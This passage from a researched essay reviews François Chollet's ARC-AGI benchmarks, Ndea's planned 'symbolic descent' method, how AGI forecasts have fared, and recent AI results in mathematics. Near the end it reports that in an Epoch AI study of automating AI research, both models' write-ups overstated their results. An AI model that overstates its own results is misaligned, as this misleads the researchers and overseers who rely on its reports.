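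SOAR, which won second prize for its paper, came closer to Ndea's plan. It uses an LLM to search for programs, then trains the LLM on those search attempts. It solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks without a hand-designed set of operations, which partly answers the objections about fixed operations and built-in knowledge. But an LLM guides the search, so SOAR also supports the view that developers can add program search to existing models without replacing deep learning.

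Chollet and colleagues argued that reasoning models were reliable only in subjects that their training covered well and that offered clear feedback. They had noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's colour code correctly, for instance treating the digit 3 as green, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor colours. Its training data almost certainly included a lot of ARC data. They believed that such data was helping models on both versions of the test but couldn't tell how much. They still credited reasoning models with some fluid intelligence.

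By March 2026, Chollet considered ARC-AGI-2 saturated too, according to Summify. He attributed this to reinforcement learning with checkable feedback, and said such training could make models more useful without making them better at handling novelty. He may be right, but he could explain almost any high score on a familiar kind of puzzle this way. The organisers intended ARC-AGI-3 to be a fairer test.

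### Symbolic descent

On the same podcast, Chollet described the learning method Ndea is trying to develop, which he calls symbolic descent. It would be the equivalent for programs of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. This doesn't work for ordinary programs, because there is nothing halfway between an instruction to mirror a grid and one to rotate it.

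According to Summify, the method is meant to find the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. This follows the principle of minimum description length, which holds that a shorter explanation is more likely to work on new cases. A program that listed the output grids in a puzzle's examples would reproduce them, but it would be long and useless on the next grid. The rule "recolour the largest object" is much shorter and might work on that grid too.

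Chollet's description of symbolic descent as an alternative to deep learning goes further than the launch statement. But the company has not given up neural networks. When Ndea advertised for a search specialist in February 2026, it asked for experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning. Ndea probably plans to use networks to help with the search, with a program as the finished model.

Summify reports that Chollet put the chance of success at around 10–15%. This fits The Decoder's report at the launch, which quoted him as seeing a "small but real chance" of a breakthrough. Ndea's posts on X in the first half of 2026 contain no algorithm for symbolic descent and no test results, so outsiders have little basis for their own estimate.

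## Forecasts about AGI and how they have fared

Several of Chollet's predictions can be checked, though not yet the odds he gave for Ndea. He forecast how AI would do on each version of ARC-AGI, and by 2026 he had also predicted the year AGI would arrive.

### What the founders predicted

In June 2024, as ARC Prize opened, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet for *LLMs won't lead to AGI*. Patel asked what it would mean if the largest LLM of the following year solved 80% of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet doubted that this would happen, but said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks unlike anything in its training data.

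That year Chollet also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisited the remark, which estimates a delay but gives no arrival date, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. At the AGI-24 conference in August, Chollet argued that LLMs could not scale to AGI and that fixes for their weaknesses were superficial and brittle. Knoop was no more specific about timing. He expected AGI to come through gradual improvements, which would leave time to assess and regulate it, according to Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*.

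Chollet's doubt about the 80% score proved wrong within six months, when o3-preview reached 87.5%. He had added that a high score would mean little if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles, but OpenAI disclosed training on only 300. One could also defend the prediction by arguing that o3 was not an LLM, though an OpenAI researcher described its predecessor as one. In the o3 post, Chollet followed his own rule for changing his mind and accepted that the model could adapt to new tasks.

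In the same post, Chollet forecast that these abilities would compete with human work on cost "within a fairly short timeline", according to ARC Prize. This was a good forecast. A year later, GPT-5.2 was solving ARC-AGI-1 tasks for about $12 each, a little over twice what ARC Prize had paid people.

The post did not estimate when AGI would come, and the founders gave no date when they launched Ndea in January 2025. The Decoder reported that Chollet saw a "small but real chance" of a breakthrough to AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving. Ndea's launch statement compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012, when neural networks were starting to win image-recognition contests. Deep learning took another ten years to produce ChatGPT. A similar pace would put Ndea's equivalent in the mid-2030s, though the founders did not draw that conclusion.

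Knoop, by then Ndea's chief executive, discussed AGI timelines in the Gradient Dissent episode *R1, OpenAI’s o3, and the ARC-AGI Benchmark* (2025), released that February. The episode's description mentions the subject but gives no date for AGI.

Chollet remained sceptical of scaling through 2025. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, had "plateaued on true generalization".

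In his Y Combinator interview of 27 March 2026, Chollet predicted AGI around 2030. The available sources don't support a more precise date. The show notes for the podcast, Lightcone (2026), list a chapter called "AGI by 2030?". Summify's machine-made summary gives his prediction once as AGI by 2030 and once as AGI "as early as 2030", which would make 2030 the earliest likely year rather than a deadline. He expected ARC-AGI to be on its sixth or seventh version by then. That is consistent with about one version a year, the gap between the second version in March 2025 and the third in March 2026.

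Chollet gave Ndea low odds in the same interview, so he presumably thought someone else would probably build AGI first, perhaps by extending existing models. That is a large change from his position in August 2024.

Chollet seems to have moved his date for AGI earlier again in September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported the revision, citing The Decoder, but gave no new year. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, started by kibae, quoted his reasoning. He had expected a leading model to master ARC-AGI-3 about a year after its release, depending on how directly companies targeted it, but it took six months, "about 2x faster than I anticipated". The quotation is about the test, so it doesn't show how far he moved his date for AGI.

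### People who expected AGI sooner

Others drew a bolder conclusion from o3. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that the first reasoning models convinced much of the AI world in early 2025 that transformative AGI was near. In the second half of the year, predicted timelines grew longer than they had been before those models appeared.

Chollet had warned against the first swing in forecasts. In the January 2025 remark on Willison's weblog, he added that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "rather little" about how close a system was to human intelligence.

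By September 2026 the dispute was about whether AGI had already arrived. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as its first model of the AGI era, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, challenged Brockman in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) the day the results came out. He found the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

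### ARC-AGI-2

In December 2024 Chollet predicted that ARC-AGI-2 could reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% without training.

Chollet was right that o3 would score below 30% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), he and his colleagues reported that it scored 3%. They tested the released model, not the o3-preview he had written about, but the score was so far below 30% that the difference probably doesn't matter.

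The prediction about people is harder to judge. The organisers tested more than 400 people and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The average participant solved about 60%. This doesn't contradict a forecast about smart people, but it shows that many tasks were not easy for everyone. Chollet had overestimated ordinary people before. He told Patel they scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-1, but the H-ARC study found an average of 64.2% on the public evaluation set. His figure may have come from easier tasks.

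In 18 months, the best models went from almost complete failure to the level Chollet expected of a smart person. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions, work out how the game responds, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

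When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connected it to the games.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

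| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI employee's estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | – |

The scores for Sol and Opus 5 in the standard setup come from Pixel Magazine. Mowshowitz reported both GPT-6.2 Astra scores, and gave the Fable score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported the perfect score and said users were still finding faults in the model.

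In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributed the near-perfect September result to the setup. The table only partly supports this. The adapted setup added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, but an OpenAI employee wrote in the thread kibae started that it would have raised Sol's score to only about 30%. The newer model was far better in either setup. The employee also wrote that the adapted setup used the default settings of OpenAI's own products and that the company had not tuned it for the test.

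ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing models from different companies. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves. If the adapted scores count, Chollet's forecast that models would master the test in about a year was too cautious. A score of 79% after eight months in the standard setup doesn't settle whether the forecast was right.

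GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning setting and 38.6% at medium. The maximum setting also cost less, about $26,000 compared with about $48,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

This comes close to the human efficiency that Chollet's definition of AGI requires, but counting moves does not measure what the player already knew. Chollet's 2019 formula penalises prior knowledge, and GPT-6 Astra began the games with far more training than any person. The games also cover only a small part of what a person can learn.

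ARC Prize found that OpenAI's model recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. The finding also supports the view of Ndea's founders that symbols matter, but it weakens the case for a separate laboratory, because the model did this without Ndea's method.

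### Chollet's test for AGI

Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 clearly showed that people could still create such tasks. By November, it no longer clearly showed this in the adapted setup.

A newer test suggests that such tasks still exist but are becoming harder to find. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google assembled 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The five averaged 86% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every repeated attempt.

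Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Bober-Irizar similarly found that o3-preview often failed because it misread large grids.

By Chollet's criterion, AGI had not arrived by late November 2026. The margin depends heavily on the consistency requirement, and people also make careless mistakes when answering many similar questions. The 86% would be more informative beside a score for people held to the same rule.

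The criterion is better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. One good set of easy tasks that AI fails is enough to show that AGI is absent, but failure to find such a set may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

### Whether AI can invent

SiliconANGLE reported that the founders started Ndea to build a system that could "invent, adapt and innovate" on its own. They argued, in part, that deep learning alone would struggle with open-ended problems, where nobody knows the method in advance.

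Models built on deep learning have since solved problems of this kind in mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem, open for decades, concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules that transform one point of a space into another. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, keeps some part of the space within itself. That part must contain more than the zero point but less than the whole space. Claude constructed an operator for which no such part exists, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

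GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open problems in a FrontierMath collection, and no other model solved any, according to Pixel Magazine. Attempts cost up to $300 each, and extra runs that did not count towards the official score cost more than $220,000.

AI did much worse at inventing a way to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results.

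These findings conflict less than they seem to. An unreleased Anthropic model found the counterexample, whereas Epoch AI used older public models, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the models' general ability. The tasks also give different feedback. A computer can check a formal proof, but someone testing a training method has to pay for an experiment and then decide whether a small improvement is real.

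The broad claim that deep learning cannot solve open-ended problems is therefore wrong, at least in mathematics. The Epoch AI result fits a narrower claim that current models invent poorly when feedback is slow and noisy. Two newer models did better on the same task, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.
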